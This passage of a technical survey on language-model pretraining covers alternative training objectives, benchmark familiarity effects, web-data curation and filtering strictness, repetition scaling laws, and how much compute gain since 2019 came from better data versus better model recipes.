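| Average of eight tests, no fine-tuning | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |
| HumanEval (code), pass@64 after fine-tuning | 39.0 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) after fine-tuning | 47.7 | 48.6 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) after fine-tuning | 24.8 | 23.2 | 25.0 |

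Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the extra objective made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. Teoh traces part of the harm to noise. Let p be a prediction made several tokens early, q the model's ordinary next-token prediction for the same position, and x the token that actually occurs there. The training signal is proportional to

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The second bracket contains the randomness in which token occurred. It makes up about 80% of the multi-token signal that reaches the shared network, and its signal-to-noise ratio is about a quarter of the first bracket's. The "soft" version drops this bracket for the shared network and the extra prediction heads, which in effect trains the early prediction to match the later one.

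The comparison holds data equal but not compute. Multi-token training took 26% more operations per token, so with the same compute the next-token model could have trained on 26% more text. Gains as small as those in the table might disappear if compute were equal.

### Rewarding reasoning during pretraining

Some objectives keep the next token as the target but let the model reason before it predicts. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning, guesses the next token and earns a reward if the guess is right. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a finer reward:

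r = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't reason first. The reward is positive when the reasoning makes the actual next token more probable. For each chosen position, the model writes several separate lines of reasoning, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The method can use any text because it doesn't need checked answers.

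The team applied RLP to models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. With 170 million tokens of reasoning text, RLP brought Qwen3-1.7B-Base to an average of 43.4 on mathematics and science tests. Ordinary next-token training with the same compute, which covered about 35 times as many tokens, reached 38.0. Across six corpora, RLP's averages ranged from 41.4 to 43.4. In this experiment, changing the objective moved the score by 5.3 points, compared with at most 1.9 for changing the text. But none of the corpora was deliberately poor, and a wider range of text could easily have reversed the comparison.

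*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticizes reinforcement pretraining for using a proxy reward. A text can continue in many valid ways, but the reward favors the one the writer chose. RLP may therefore get more reasoning out of the same text without bringing the target closer to a correct or useful answer.

### Changing the target after pretraining

Fine-tuning and RL replace the pretraining target with a new one, so a poor initial choice might not matter in the end. An older experiment supports this for the choice of objective. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained models with 4.8 or 11 billion parameters on 168 billion tokens, using either next-token prediction or an objective that hides short spans of text. They then fine-tuned the models on 13 billion tokens of tasks written as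 prompts.

The best training objective depended on whether the model was fine-tuned after pretraining. Without fine-tuning, a left-to-right model trained to predict the next token scored best, with 44.2% on a set of tests where guessing scores 32.9%. That comparison left out the masked models, which need fine-tuning before they can handle prompts. After fine-tuning, the best model was one pretrained to fill in masked spans. It had twice as many parameters as the left-to-right model, although both took about the same compute to train.

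Switching objectives after pretraining also took fewer tokens than training from scratch. A model pretrained on next-token prediction needed only 30% as many tokens to reach a given masked-prediction loss as a model of the same design trained from scratch. For the switch from masked prediction to next-token prediction, the figure was 63%. A developer who chose the less suitable objective would have to train the model further, but would keep much of what it had learned.

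The RLP experiments show a similar pattern. On the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, RLP led ordinary pretraining by 18.5 points before post-training and by 2.8 points after both versions had the same SFT and RL. On the smaller Qwen model, post-training cut RLP's lead over continued next-token training on the same tokens from 5.2 points to 2.6. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe these gains as compounding, but in both cases ordinary post-training closed at least half of the gap.

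Changes made late in training can matter most when the original objective is far from what the model is meant to do. Next-token prediction does little to train a model to follow instructions, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that the largest gain from InstructGPT's post-training was in instruction following.

A late correction still has to use a better target. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors reviewed patients with high cost scores before enrolling them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If the doctors had instead chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%, close to the 29.2% expected if the hospital had ignored the cost score and ranked everyone by predicted illness.

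Post-training can introduce its own wrong target. When another language model grades open-ended answers, as in Olmo 3's RL stage, the grade becomes Y′, and further training moves the model toward answers the grader scores highly. The pretrained model also affects which answers are available to later training. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of post-training in which a model is trained to increase its reward while staying close to its pretrained version. In that setting, the pretrained model's accuracy controls how plausible its output is and how many options post-training effectively has. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise finds that the pretraining mix limits what RL can achieve, even when RL starts early.

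None of these experiments varies the pretraining objective, data quality and alignment training together, so they don't show how large the three effects are relative to each other. They also test knowledge, reasoning, code and language tasks rather than honesty or refusals, so how much the pretraining objective affects those behaviors remains open.

### Text in the format of questions and instructions

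Developers increasingly train models on question-answer and instruction-response pairs before SFT, as the Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon teams did. The finished models don't show how much the format contributed. When a language model turns a web page into questions and answers, it may also add facts, spell out steps and remove clutter. To isolate the format's effect, researchers could train one model on prose and another on questions and answers containing the same facts, with the two corpora matched for length and clarity. Both models would then get the same post-training, since post-training teaches the format anyway.

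Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolate simpler changes of format in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on many passes over 75 million tokens and always tested it on ordinary next-token prediction. With unaltered text, the lowest loss was 4.015. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered it to 3.841, and reading half of the samples backward lowered it to 3.910. When the model had to predict a token one to five places ahead, with each distance equally likely, the loss was 4.016. Keeping most of the weight on the next token lowered it to 3.870.

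Chen and colleagues conclude that an altered format helps only if it stays close to the test. Their main example of a format that doesn't help is fill-in-the-middle, which moves the middle of a text to the end so that the model sees the text on both sides before predicting it. They report no benefit, although its lowest loss, 3.947, was below the baseline and almost the same as the 3.942 from reading a quarter of the samples backward, but it did overfit sooner. A test of filling gaps in code might have ranked the formats differently.

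### Practicing for the test

A model can also score higher on a benchmark because it is familiar with the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving every model the same relevant training before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version that needs only one labeled example. They first train the model with RL on that example. They then train it on the benchmark questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

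They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other teams had fine-tuned from it for reasoning. The fine-tuned models led the base model by an average of 27 points before the practice, but that lead nearly disappeared afterward, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage. Practice also made the ranking of models on two mathematics benchmarks more consistent. In a separate check, models that practiced on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half, so memorizing questions can't explain much of the improvement.

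Because the lead vanished, Wang and Heckel think much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave the base model was also RL on mathematics problems, so the model may have learned some of the same skills as the fine-tuned models. The experiment shows that a short round of training can close the gap, but it can't fully separate familiarity from skill.

### How the test picks the recipe

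A test built around the wrong target will favor a model trained on that target. Before the health-care study, the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the tool they studied looked sound by that standard.

Even without such a mistake, different reasonable tests lead to different choices. In Teoh's experiment, a developer who looked at perplexity on web text would choose next-token prediction over standard multi-token prediction. One who looked at code after fine-tuning would choose multi-token prediction, and the two mathematics tests give conflicting results. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that the masked model's lead after fine-tuning was large on one collection of tasks and small on another. Testing a diffusion model also involves choosing the number of generation steps, because more steps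 can improve the output but require more computation. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that comparisons based on a single number are easy to misread.

The timing of a test matters too. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) continued training Llama-3-8B on a mix rich in long documents. The model's scores on finding and ranking information, measured after SFT, kept rising with more of this training. Before SFT, the improvement was less clear or absent, so a team that tested only the base model might have stopped training too early.

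Benchmarks can also directly determine which text a model is trained on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) represents benchmark questions and web documents as points in the same space and scores each document by how close it is to the questions. A classifier then extends the scores to the full corpus. Most of the selected documents don't closely resemble test questions, but different benchmarks would produce a different training set.

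## How pretraining data is curated and when curation pays

Data curation discards most crawled web text. The Olmo 3 team kept about 4% of its crawled documents, and some pipelines are stricter. Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, so the value of filtering depends on how long the developer plans to train the model. A strict filter can help a short training run but hurt a long one, which has to repeat the same text many times.

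### From web pages to a training corpus

Researchers test curation steps with ablations on small models. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned this practice into a public benchmark. They released a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed the model design and training settings at each of five scales, and scored each corpus by how well the models trained on it performed. One of the paper's many authors worked at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Unless noted otherwise, the scores below are for their 1.4-billion-parameter models and are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

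Curation starts with text extraction, which pulls the readable text out of a page's HTML and drops menus, advertisements and code. Models trained on text from two dedicated extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5, compared with 20.7 for the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. Several well-known older corpora used the ready-made text.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which waste training compute and encourage memorization. One common method, MinHash, estimates how many short word sequences two pages share and treats pages above a chosen threshold as duplicates. Li and colleagues compared it with a faster method on 7-billion-parameter models and found a difference of no more than 0.2 points. That result helps a developer choose between methods but doesn't show how much deduplication improves a model.

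Rule-based filters select text by simple properties such as language, length and repeated lines. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several of these filters to a sample of the same pool. A filter for English kept 28% of the tokens, a filter against repetition kept 45%, and a filter requiring at least two common English words, such as "the" and "with", kept 50%. A full set of such rules kept 13%.

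Classifier filters then rank the remaining pages with a trained model. Li and colleagues compared several ways of doing this.

| What the filter favors | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules only, no ranking | 27.5 |
| Pages with a high PageRank, a measure based on incoming links | 26.1 |
| Pages that differ in meaning from those already kept | 27.1 |
| Pages that a language model rates as helpful | 28.6 |
| Pages that a small model trained on reference text can predict well | 29.0 |
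| Pages that resemble chosen examples, according to a simple word-based classifier | 30.2 |

The winning classifier, fastText, is far simpler than a language model. Its training examples made a large difference. The 7-billion-parameter models scored 35.7 when the examples of good text came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were instructions with responses and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. Human judgments of quality did little to help choose pages. The successful examples resemble the question-and-answer format of many tests, so some of the gain may come from format. However, the team found that instruction tuning still improved the resulting model.

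FineWeb-Edu, another widely used corpus, selects web pages for educational value. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of it scored 37.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same model scored 38.3% after training on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the corpus that Li and colleagues built with their best filter. On this test, the better filter cut the compute needed for a similar score by about half.

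Mixing means choosing how much of the data comes from each source. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised the score by 2.2 points for C4, an older and loosely filtered corpus, but lowered it by 1.6 for DCLM-Baseline. Their tests focus on language understanding, so a developer who wanted a coding model would probably choose a different mix.

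Synthetic rewriting adds text by having a model rewrite existing documents. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to turn web pages into encyclopedia-style articles, question-and-answer pairs or textbook chapters. A mix of rewritten and original text worked better than either alone, and the best ratio changed with the compute budget.

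Developers also filter for safety, a separate aim that these scores don't measure.

### The DataComp-LM result and its successors

DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool it was drawn from. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this corpus, scored 64% on MMLU. The best earlier model with public training data scored 6.6 points lower and used more compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, using 6.6 times as much compute as the model trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline.

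Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues removed text that matched MMLU questions and repeated a smaller training run, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. The final model had other advantages, because its training also included code and mathematics and ended on a more strictly filtered mix. The team varied one curation step at a time and could not fully explore variation between random seeds.

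Newer public pipelines have overtaken DCLM-Baseline. *FLUX* (2026) reports that its pipeline, designed to discard less text, produced better models than DCLM and FineWeb did at sizes from 530 million to 3 billion parameters. Open developers also now work with larger collections, such as the 9.3-trillion-token pool behind Olmo 3.

Researchers have also moved beyond DataComp-LM's way of comparing filters. At every scale, the benchmark supplies about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on, so a filter can keep as little as 2% of the pool without the model repeating any data. This setup suits short runs on a huge archive, but it hides the main drawback of strict filtering, which is that longer runs may have to repeat the data that remains.

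### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Suppose a developer has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and enough compute to train on 5 trillion. Keeping the best 10% leaves 1 trillion tokens, so the model makes five passes over them. Keeping the best 30% leaves 3 trillion, for about 1.7 passes. The stricter filter produces a better model only if its better text makes up for the extra repetition.

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for the cost of repetition, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out as

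D′ = U · [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant. D′ is the equivalent amount of fresh text, which replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The first few repeats count almost as much as fresh text, but D′ can never exceed U(1 + R\*). In its summary of the 2023 experiments, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that about four passes worked almost as well as fresh text, and that worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at 40.

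The table applies the formula to the 10-trillion-token pool, with an illustrative R\* of 15.

| Share kept | Passes, 5 trillion token budget | Equivalent fresh tokens | Passes, 50 trillion token budget | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 trillion | 50 | 15 trillion |
| 30% | 1.7 | 5.0 trillion | 16.7 | 32 trillion |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5.0 trillion | 5 | 45 trillion |

With the smaller budget, repetition reduces the strict filter's equivalent tokens by only about a tenth, so the filter is worth using even if its text is only slightly better. With the larger budget, the 30% filter provides twice as many equivalent tokens as the strict one, so the strictly filtered text would have to be much better to compensate.

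This formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that heavy repetition made the loss rise, particularly for large models with little text. Their simplest law adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^a + B/[U(1 + R)]^b + P · R · N/U

Repeated tokens still count as training data in the third term. The last term adds a penalty for overfitting, and the fitted parameter P sets its strength. In the example with a budget of 5 trillion tokens, R/U is 18 times as large for the 10% filter as for the 30% filter, so the penalty for a model of a given size is also 18 times as large.

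The new law also changes the recommended model size. Under the 2023 law, the recommendation for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations was 950 million parameters and seven passes. Under the new law, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller. Strong weight decay, which also helped next-token prediction in Xu and colleagues' experiments, cut the penalty by about 70%.

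In these tests, the models had 0.8 to 4.4 parameters per unique token. A 32-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion unique tokens has 0.03, so its penalty for the same number of passes would be far smaller. A theoretical analysis of simpler models, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), also finds that the useful number of passes grows with dataset size. Limits on repetition measured on small corpora may therefore be too strict for large ones.

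Repetition also does less damage when only part of the corpus repeats. Sedova and colleagues mixed a scarce source with plentiful web text in more than 2,000 training runs. The best number of passes over the scarce source reached 15 to 20, because the web text kept supplying new material.

The same team tested how strict a quality filter should be when the model also trains on unfiltered text. Early in training, the top 5% of pages gave the lowest loss. After about 5 billion tokens, the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens. The looser filter gave a lower loss even though the team measured it on the examples used to train the quality classifier, which should favor strict filtering.

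A developer doesn't have to choose a single cutoff. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, a study from ByteDance, sorted web pages into quality bands and fitted a formula for the total information a model gains:

I = Σ f · M · log K · (1 − e^(−λr/log K))

The sum runs over the bands. M is the number of unique tokens in a band, r is how many times the model reads them, and f is the band's fitted information per token. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on the size of the model. Loss falls as I^(−0.044). The formula was fitted to 27 runs with at most 1.2 billion parameters. Its predictions of loss for new mixes and for models of up to 7 billion parameters were off by 0.15% on average.

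For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the formula gave a mix with half of the training tokens from the top 5% of pages and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. If the pool has as many tokens as the training budget, as in most of the runs, the model trains on the best pages about ten times and the next band about three times. This mix gave a lower loss than the four others tested.

### How quality changes the scaling law

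A simple way to include quality in a scaling law is to treat good text as if there were more of it. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), for example, does this with a single quality factor. To test whether such a correction is enough, Ardalani and colleagues built QualityPajama, 23 versions of a Common Crawl corpus, 14 made with filters and 9 with synthetic text. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla law separately for each version.

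Changes in quality affected all five terms: the exponents a and b, the coefficients A and B, and the minimum loss E. The coefficients tended to rise with their exponents, so a corpus on which loss falls faster may start with a higher loss, and which of two corpora gives the lower loss can change as training grows. At the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the corpus.

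The largest reported gain came from deduplication. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text but cut the compute needed for a given loss about 100-fold. Removing near-copies as well reportedly cut it another tenfold, for a total of 300-fold. Those two reductions would multiply to about 1,000-fold, so the figures are inconsistent unless they refer to different levels of loss.

The fits are also unstable. In the deduplication example, the fitted minimum loss was 0.50 before exact copies were removed and 0.05 after. A loss of 0.05 would mean that a perfect model gave the actual next token a probability of about 95%, which is implausible for ordinary text. Of 299 combinations of training corpus and test text, 59% had a fitted minimum below 0.1. Ardalani and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that pulls the minimum toward a more realistic value, which reduced the share to 3.3%. They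 found the same general shifts in the other terms. The conclusion that quality affects more than the data term is therefore better supported than the 100-fold saving.

### A constant multiplier or a temporary advantage

Many comparisons treat curation as multiplying effective compute by the same factor at every budget. The estimate that better data has brought a 12-fold gain since 2019 is one example. Some evidence from DataComp-LM fits this view. Across ten curation methods, the scores of 412-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.885 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, which used about 280 times as much compute.

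The opposing view is that large models can tolerate noise and benefit from volume, so the advantage of filtering shrinks and eventually reverses. Mohri and colleagues tested this by keeping the data pool fixed while increasing model size and the number of passes. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text initially gave the worst results, but it beat all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking most of the filtered versions.

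Even deliberately corrupted text could improve a model. The team took additional web pages, shuffled the words in each and added them to the sample. Models with 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount of shuffled text, where they had not yet caught up when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words tend to appear together. Adding random strings of letters did harm, but the harm shrank as models grew.

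False text is a different problem from noisy text. A model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads that often enough. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. Their check was brief, and the ratio could be different in a subject where falsehoods are common.

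The disagreement comes largely from the size of the pool. In DataComp-LM, every filter starts with more text than the model can process in training. In the 670-million-token experiment, the strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, which a model with a billion parameters can easily memorize. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat rule-based filtering after about one pass when the pool held 670 million tokens, and after about ten when it held 10 billion.

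Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens. They predict that training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on rule-filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. One version of the projection assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for around 40 passes over the entire pool. The extrapolation covers only the rule-based filter, and the experiments leave out post-training and mixture-of-experts models. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important while compute is limited.

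Selection sometimes helps larger models more than smaller ones. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models in a language they had barely seen. Selecting educational text clearly helped the 7-billion-parameter model, even compared with training on the much larger full corpus. With selection, the 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 0.7 points higher when both versions trained on the same number of tokens, but about that much lower when the unfiltered version trained on the full corpus. These models had already learned from other text, which may have reduced the amount of new text they needed.

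The evidence favors filtering when developers have far more web text than they can train on. The best filtering cutoff loosens as the training budget grows, so a multiplier measured at one budget shouldn't be applied to a much larger one.

### Whether small experiments pick the right corpus

Curation depends on small models giving the same ranking of corpora as large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. For each pair of corpora, it compared the ranking from smaller models with the ranking at 1 billion parameters. The rankings from 150-million-parameter models matched for about 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

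Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. The choice of measurement mattered more. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests, the probability a small model gave to the correct answer predicted more than 80% of decisions with 0.01% of the target compute. The Olmo 3 team also measured this probability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses the same 25 corpora, notes that small models' accuracy is noisy and that loss on general text is a poor guide to benchmark results.

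Wang and colleagues, who found that a small change in learning rate can reverse a ranking, explain why with one training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in test loss is approximately

−η · (g\_test · g\_train) + (η²/2) · g\_trainᵀ H g\_train

The vectors g are the gradients of the test and training losses, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term measures how closely the training gradient aligns with the test gradient. It dominates at very low learning rates, which keeps the ranking stable, but at ordinary rates the second term can outweigh a small difference in the first.

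Repetition can also spoil a small experiment. If a developer tests a mix with a sixteenth of the training tokens but the full set of scarce, high-quality text, the model repeats that text only a sixteenth as often as it will in the real run. The test then recommends too much of it. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, corrected this by shrinking the scarce source by the same factor as the budget, which keeps the number of passes the same:

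(T/16) · h / (n/16) = T · h / n

T is the full training budget, h is the share of training from the scarce source, and n is the size of that source. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles and general web text, the uncorrected test missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, and the corrected test missed it by 10. The correction made results worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. Uncorrected tests at four budgets also came close to the best mix, but together they used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

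Model size still affects results when small and large models make the same number of passes over the data. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes over Wikipedia-derived text than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes were better, with a loss 0.139 lower. Small runs are most reliable when every corpus supplies enough fresh text. A developer who expects heavy repetition needs tests closer to the final model's size.

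### Different text early and late in training

Most filters give a page one score for the whole run. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found that the most influential kinds of text change as training proceeds. They defined the influence of a training step as how far it moves the model toward its final parameters. If θ is the model's current parameters, θ\* its final ones and Δ the change made by the step, the influence is

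‖θ\* − θ‖² − ‖θ\* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δ · (θ\* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

A training step has positive influence if it moves the model toward its final state and negative influence if it moves the model away. The team divided this influence among individual texts and estimated it from model copies saved during 18 training runs, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Literature was more influential early in training, and science and technology later. The pattern was broadly the same across model sizes, starting parameters and data orders. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the one studied most closely, almost every text moved the model toward its final state during the first half of training, but by the end 8–10% of texts moved it away.

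The finding fits the common practice of saving mathematics and code for mid-training, but it doesn't show that this order produces a better model. Distance to the final parameters isn't a measure of ability, and a run with a different data order would have ended at different parameters. The estimates are also least reliable early in training. In a check on the smallest model, they correlated with exact values at 0.62 near the start and 0.95 late in the run. To find out whether the order matters, researchers would have to train models on the same texts in different orders and compare the results.

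## Data, model design and compute compared over the years and between developers

Between 2019 and 2025, better public text corpora cut the compute needed to reach a given test score about 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it about 3.7-fold. These figures come from an experiment that Patel and Han published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. They trained their own models with combinations of old and new recipes and corpora, which avoids the selection bias in regressions on published models.

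### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Patel and Han chose public model recipes and text corpora to represent the years from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network design, optimizer, starting parameters and training settings. The oldest recipe is GPT-2's and the newest is OLMo 2's. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web, and its makers used a trained classifier to select pages.

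The models' compute budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. For each combination and budget, Patel and Han picked the model size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. To compare models across corpora, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They then converted the score differences into compute-equivalent gains.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year, with error range | Gain over six years |
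|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Both together | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

Independent gains in compute multiply, so their shares are best calculated from logarithms. Data's share of the two separate gains is ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7), or about two thirds.

Newer versions did not always score higher. The Pile, a mix of 22 sources including scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect the Pile to do better in longer runs because it is much larger. The NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but scored lower at 10¹⁹ operations, even though its loss on held-out web text was better. Patel and Han suspect that noise in the benchmarks explains the lower score.

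### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and model design are mostly independent. They modelled each of the 49 scores from the grid at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations as the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect, which explained 88% of the variance.

If the gains were fully independent in terms of compute, the joint gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. It is 1.57⁶, or about 15. Patel and Han say they measured the joint gain directly rather than multiplying the separate ones, but they don't explain the gap. The reported error ranges are too narrow to account for it, because the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to about 26, while the high end of the joint range is about 20.

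The 88% figure doesn't rule out a shortfall of this size. The four corners of the grid have gains of 1, 3.7, 12 and 15. On a logarithmic scale, the sum of one data effect and one model effect explains 94% of the variance among them, although the joint gain is only a third of the product of the two separate gains. The fit is good because the corpus makes such a large difference overall, so it is weak evidence of how much a new recipe adds once the corpus is already good. In the full grid, the remaining 12% of the variance also includes noise, since each combination had only one run.

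One possible explanation is that good data and a good recipe partly solve the same problem. Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable when they trained on the Pile. A more stable recipe may help more on a messy corpus than on a clean one.

Scale could also be responsible. The better corpus alone lets a model match the 2019 score with 8.3 × 10¹⁷ operations instead of 10¹⁹. For the gains to multiply, the better recipe would have to cut that much smaller budget by a further factor of 3.7. It may not if its advantage grows with compute, or if models that small score close to chance with either recipe.

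A third possibility is that the newest combination improves faster with compute. Suppose it leads the oldest by 8 points. If its score rises by 2 points with every doubling of compute, that lead equals four doublings, or a factor of 16, but at 3 points per doubling it equals a factor of only about 6. Gains can therefore add up in points and still fall short when converted into compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when changes to model design were combined. Multiplying their separate estimates for the changes between the LSTM and a modern Transformer gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold. In both studies, the product of the separate estimates is nearly three times the combined result.

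Data's share of the credit changes when it is calculated from the joint gain of 15. Improving the data first brings a factor of 12, which is 92% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Improving it last brings only 15/3.7, or about 4, which is 52%. The Shapley value, the average of these two shares, is 72%. These figures assume that Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the same starting combination. "About two thirds" is a reasonable middle estimate, but because of the interaction, the share could be anywhere from half to nine tenths.

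### How far the result carries

The largest compute budget in the experiment was about a hundred-thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining compute. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making larger budgets usable. Many design changes keep large runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long, and these benefits barely appear in a small run. Some changes, such as a method in Llama 3 that saves memory when the model generates text, don't reduce training compute at all. Patel and Han also used one tokenizer throughout, so they left out improvements in how models split text.

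The starting year also understates the contribution of model design, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the comparison leaves out the move from LSTMs. Every combination was given its best model size, which excludes any gain from following the Chinchilla advice on splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens. The factor of 3.7 measures refinements to the Transformer, and an experiment that began in 2016 would have given design a larger share.

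Patel and Han note that filtering may matter less for large models. The amount of text matters more as compute grows, but their runs were too small to show this. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train on about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough to avoid repetition. A run as long as Olmo 3's would go through OpenWebText about 600 times. At that scale, a 2025 corpus would have a large advantage from its size alone.

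Patel and Han tuned little besides the peak learning rate. They fitted a formula for the best rate to a few test runs, except with OLMo 2, where they used the settings its developers had published for small models. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error ranges.

The benchmarks favor corpora with plenty of ordinary English prose. Different corpora would probably do better on tests of coding or problem solving, as the Pile's low score suggests. The experiment also leaves out synthetic text, expert-written text and newly collected sources. Most of the corpora are selected from the same Common Crawl archive, which limits how much developers can gain from better selection.

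### The 2024 estimate and its revisions

The 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues, which gave most of the credit to scale, used a version of the Chinchilla law with a yearly improvement in each term:

L = (A/N^a) · e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^b) · e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates g and h describe how quickly the penalties for a small model and for limited text, respectively, shrink over time. The team left out the minimum loss because they could not estimate it well from their data. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but their data do not directly show a gain that large.

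They then took pairs of models and used Shapley values to divide up the improvement from one to the other. The table gives some of their results. "RNN" stands for recurrent neural network, the family of designs that includes the LSTM.

| Models compared | More parameters | More tokens | More efficient use of parameters | More efficient use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
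| RNN (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 48.4% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

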